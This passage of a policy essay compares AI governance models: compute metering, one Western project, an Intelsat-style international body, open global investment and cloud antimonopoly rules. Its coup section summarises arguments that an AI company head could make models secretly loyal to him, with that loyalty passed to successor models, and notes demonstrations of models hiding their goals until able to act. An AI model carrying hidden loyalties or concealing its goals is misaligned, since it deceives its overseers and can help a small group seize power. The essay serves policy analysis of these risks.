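Renting makes enforcement easier too. Suppose a law requires an outside audit before a developer offers a powerful new model to the public. The cloud company could ask for the audit before supplying the chips, and cut the developer off later if it broke the rules. Sastry and colleagues would have a regulator set the conditions and the cloud company carry them out, rather than leave the decision to the company, which earns money by supplying the chips.

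Compute can therefore help provide information and impose consequences, two parts of accountability as Bovens defines it, but it can't replace the questioning that comes between them. If a meter records that a company used 20,000 chips for three months, somebody still has to ask what the company trained and check whether the answer is true.

Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain had no independent technical way to check companies' compute figures. The European and American rules, including the American order that President Trump revoked, relied on companies' own reports, and Britain relied on voluntary cooperation. Cloud companies' billing records could help now, but a customer can split its work among several providers so that none of them sees the total. Chips that securely count their own calculations would be harder to evade. By one estimate that Ansari cites,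 they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Chip manufacturing may be less concentrated by the end of those five and a half to eight years.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute, as long as larger training runs keep producing better results. If they are right, compute rules can cover each new generation of models when it first appears, but will gradually become less effective as reproducing those models takes less compute.

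This kind of control over an open-weight model ends almost as soon as the developer publishes the weights. Suppose a stranger removes the published model's safeguards, and someone else uses that version to attack a hospital's computers. The developer can answer for its decision to publish but cannot recall the copies. The stranger may be anonymous, and the attacker may have used too little compute for any cloud company to notice. Publication spreads knowledge because outsiders can examine the model without the developer's permission, but it can also leave a court or regulator unable to reach anyone who could have prevented the harm.

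### The case that concentration is dangerous

Gradual change is not the only way that AI could free rulers from needing other people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, with far fewer helpers who might refuse or talk. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world should prepare for very capable AI.)

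Suppose a plot to seize power needs the silence of twenty people, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 12\%.$$

If AI systems do the work of all but three of the plotters, the chance rises to 73 per cent.

Davidson and his co-authors also worry that the head of an AI company could tell the systems that build its next model to make that model secretly loyal to him. The model could pass this loyalty on to its successors, some of which could end up controlling weapons or running government offices. A small group could also keep the best systems for itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons while everyone else had only much weaker ones.

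All of this depends on AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote in April 2025. Their only direct evidence is demonstrations that a model can hide its goals until it has a chance to act on them. They expect the public to press for military AI that obeys the law, but doubt that this will always be enough.

The coup report argues that the danger of a coup is greatest with a single leading project but would remain with several. A Herfindahl–Hirschman index of chip ownership doesn't measure whether a lab's staff can question the chief executive or he alone controls the best model. Electricity meters would not reveal whether a model was secretly loyal to someone either, because they only measure how much computing a company does. The report therefore recommends that independent auditors examine the models, training data and code.

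Auditors cannot examine a model they have never heard of. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that training artificial general intelligence (AGI) in secret would increase both the risk of losing control of the AI and the risk that a few people gain too much power. A small, closed team has fewer chances to catch its own mistakes, and legislators can't object to a plan they don't know about. Kokotajlo defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task, and he thinks there is a good chance that someone will train it before 2030.

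The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, and that Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until after President Roosevelt died. Toby Ord, cited in Hatz's review, concludes from the success of Soviet spies that even wartime security would not stop key ideas about AI from leaking to rivals.

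AI companies have a good reason to guard a model's weights, since a thief could run the model without any of its safeguards. But a company can protect the weights and still tell the public that it is training a model and what its safety tests found, much as the AEC could have released a veterinarian's opinion without releasing the design of the bomb. Separating what should stay secret from what can be published is harder for AI, because even the amount of compute behind a model helps competitors estimate what it would cost to match, as Sastry and colleagues point out.

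### One Western project

Some people want to merge the leading Western AI labs into a single project close to the American government, modeled on the Manhattan Project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, examines what this would change.

Labs that no longer competed with each other would have less reason to rush. Pooling their chips might also extend the American lead over China. If the lead grew from six months to twelve, the merged project could spend the extra six on safety tests and still finish first. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try harder to steal the model. One project would have fewer systems to defend but would be a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson also think that regulation could slow a race between separate companies without merging them. They think a merger would probably do more harm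 than good because it would concentrate power, though they are very unsure.

The president, senior officials and probably a few members of Congress with security clearances would know about such a project. Those members could ask questions, the president could replace the managers, and Congress could cut the budget. Voters would have to trust people who could not tell them what they had seen. The public would also lose the informal check that rival labs provide, since their engineers can recognise misconduct at a competitor and the labs have a commercial reason to expose it.

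Hadshar and Davidson consider some safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models and barring the project from political lobbying. They doubt these would last, because a powerful project could abandon a written rule more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. The AEC's history only partly supports this doubt. The agency became more open about medical research while keeping its monopoly, but outsiders forced many of its later disclosures.

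### An international project modelled on Intelsat

Proposals for an international AI body are often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hatz found that most analyses of this idea also stress its limits, including the agency's trouble enforcing its rules and the difficulty of inspecting software. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Hadshar, suggests a less familiar precedent, Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites.

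In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a satellite communications network with other countries. The government feared that AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving mainly rich countries, where most of the paying customers were. Telephone and telegraph carriers held half of COMSAT's shares, and the general public held the other half. Each group had six seats on the board, and the president appointed three more directors.

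The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. Members provided the capital, paid for the service they used and received a return on their investment. They could also use all of Intelsat's inventions and technical information without charge. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology.

Votes depended on expected use, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, partly because long domestic calls to places such as Hawaii counted too. Its share would fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5 per cent. It could therefore block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members.

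If the United States wanted to award a launch contract and the Europeans objected, it could turn to Canada, Japan and Australia. Together they had 8.5 per cent of the votes, four points less than the United States needed from other members. But for budgets, contracts and launches, that requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could therefore delay the contract for two months but not block it if the other three countries backed it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

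Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and gradually took management away from COMSAT. Each country now had one vote in an assembly of governments, while a board with seats based on members' shares handled daily management. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competitors had taken much of its business.

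Member governments could obtain technical information, question COMSAT and vote down its plans, so Intelsat's private manager answered to an international forum. But that forum represented governments and telephone operators, and telephone customers had no more say over Intelsat than over other areas of foreign policy. MacAskill and Hadshar also judge Intelsat mainly by whether it built the network and served American interests, rather than by whether it was accountable to the public.

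MacAskill has drafted a treaty for an AI version in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. The founders would be the United States and eight allies, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to the supply of chips. They would ban very large training runs outside the project unless the project approved them. Votes would be based on equity, with the United States holding 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders would together have 67 per cent, just over two thirds, so the United States could need votes from other shareholders if even one ally opposed it.

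Each founding government would also have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. This would give the allies a far stronger sanction than Intelsat's members ever had, but also a dangerous one. Sastry and colleagues compare shared control of AI chips to the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorised person to open. They warn that an attacker might seize a remote switch, and that vetoes can block useful work along with dangerous work. MacAskill's notes include a milder version in which each founder could disable only its own share of the chips.

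The failure of the Baruch Plan counts against this proposal. China could join later and buy shares, but the United States would keep a majority and half the compute, which China could reasonably regard as another attempt to lock in an American lead. The allies have a stronger bargaining position than in 1964, when Europe had no satellite technology to offer, because American labs now depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. MacAskill still tentatively favours an international project, but he is more hesitant than when he first wrote the plan, and he accepts that it would underrepresent most of the world's people.

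### Shares in private labs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave AGI to companies and let the whole world invest in them, a model he calls open global investment. In the version with a single leading company, private citizens, pension funds and foreign governments could buy shares in this "AGI Corp", and American law would still apply to it.

The votes might be much less widely spread than the profits. In Bostrom's illustration, an ordinary share has one vote, while a restricted class, part of which might go to the founders, has 1,000 votes per share. If 99 of every 100 shares are ordinary and one is of the restricted class, the holders of that one per cent have

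$$\frac{1{,}000}{99 + 1{,}000} \approx 91\%$$

of the votes. Promoters of electricity holding companies separated money from control in much the same way. Bostrom says the numbers are only an example and that ideally both profits and votes would be widely spread, but a company's founders would have every reason to prefer the restricted shares.

He argues that even unequal shareholding would be fairer to the world than American nationalisation, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stock ownership and 0.96 if every American had an equal stake in the project and nobody else had any. The gap is small, and it could disappear if founders held most of the shareholder votes. Americans would also influence a national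 project through elections, in which rich and poor have one vote each.

Shareholders would learn what securities law required companies to disclose. They could question directors at meetings and vote them out if they had enough votes. Bostrom notes that the disclosure rules and whistleblower protections that come with a public listing are among the reasons AI companies have stayed private. He suggests that regulators could waive some of the rules or that a company could list overseas, where it might have to disclose less. Those options might attract more companies to the stock market, but the public would learn much less about them.

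The American government could still block a dangerous product or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or impose special taxes on it. Some data centres might go abroad to make a seizure harder. Bostrom wants politicians and wealthy people in many countries to own shares so that they have a personal reason to defend the company's property. This would protect investors from an abusive government, but some of the people deciding whether to restrict the company would lose money by doing so.

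### Innovation and utility rules

Central control may also make a technology worse. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey, who teaches at Oxford, argues that real breakthroughs come from many people exploring different ideas. He points to the Soviet Union, which put the first satellite and the first person into space but could not sustain its early success.

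The Soviet Union is an extreme comparison because its government planned nearly the whole economy, whereas a regulator can read a lab's test results without choosing its research. Intelsat also built a worldwide network in five years under an international near-monopoly, although it hired competing companies to do the technical work. Still, Sastry and colleagues accept that new conditions on access to compute could slow an industry that has grown partly because nobody needed permission to try things. They would exempt small-scale computing for this reason among others.

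Private concentration can also hold innovation back. Sitaraman and Narechania (2023) warn in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that monopoly and oligopoly can discourage investment and hamper new ideas. The rise in patenting after the Bell break-up fits their claim. Frey largely agrees about companies, saying in a 2025 podcast that concentration among the industries using AI would push them towards automating existing work instead of inventing new products. His argument therefore supports rejecting one giant project more than it supports leaving the present companies alone.

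Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, draw remedies from the law of monopolies. Others have applied similar ideas to cloud computing. Ramzanali (2025), in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, reports that Amazon has 29 per cent of cloud revenue, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. He compares the market to banking, telecommunications and air travel, which governments regulate heavily. His proposals, which he summarises in Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing*, include structural separation and a duty to treat customers neutrally. Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* also calls for a dedicated regulator with regular audits.

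Suppose Google has 100,000 new chips and both its own AI lab and Anthropic want all of them. Google gains if its lab gets ahead, so it has a reason to make Anthropic wait. A neutrality rule would forbid Google from favoring its own lab, but a regulator would have to decide what counts as fair when there are too few chips. Similar rules about access to telephone lines led to years of lawsuits after the 1996 Telecommunications Act. Structural separation avoids some of these disputes because a cloud company with no lab of its own would favor whichever customer paid more.

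Under these plans, the regulator would receive audits, customers could complain, and officials or judges could order changes. Cloud companies would be accountable for how they treat their customers, but the plans would do little about what a customer's model does to other people. Similarly, the telephone commissions that reviewed AT&T's prices did not learn about its help to intelligence agencies. Separation could even make responsibility harder to trace, because the company that owned the chips would never be the one that trained the model.

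The telephone precedent is also an imperfect fit, because most households had only one local phone company, while a large lab can rent from several clouds. However, Ramzanali identifies high switching costs as one obstacle to competition, according to The American Prospect. Small developers and universities would probably gain the most from neutral access.

### A federal department and a joint committee

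Congress could instead create a federal department for AI and a joint committee to oversee it, as it did with the AEC in 1946. Several authors in Hatz's review want a single outside body with technical expertise and a clear mandate to audit companies or respond to incidents. The coup report recommends technical capacity in both the executive and the legislature.

Companies would report to the department, which could question them and refuse them licences. The committee could question the department, and Congress could cut its budget or change its powers. In theory, this plan provides for information, questioning and consequences better than any of the others. But if the law also required the department to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, it would recreate the dual mandate. Officials would have to decide whether a safety test was worth a month's delay while legislators pressed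 them to justify the delay.

Some proposals in Hatz's review would require developers to prove that risks stayed below a set limit. If that proof were required for a licence to release an AI model, regulators would face the same pressure to approve as they did under the AEC's two-step reactor licensing, because the developer would already have paid for the training. A release licence would also come too late if the model were stolen or did harm inside the company before release, risks that lead Sastry and colleagues to favour rules on development as well as release. A training licence would come earlier, but the regulator would have no finished model to test. Requiring approval at several stages of training would ease both problems but add delay.

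The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had no laboratory, but a joint committee on AI would need staff who could test models themselves. Congress could give the new committee full access to secret files without giving it exclusive authority over AI. Other committees could then uncover what it missed, as the House Appropriations Committee did with the Michigan reactor in 1956.
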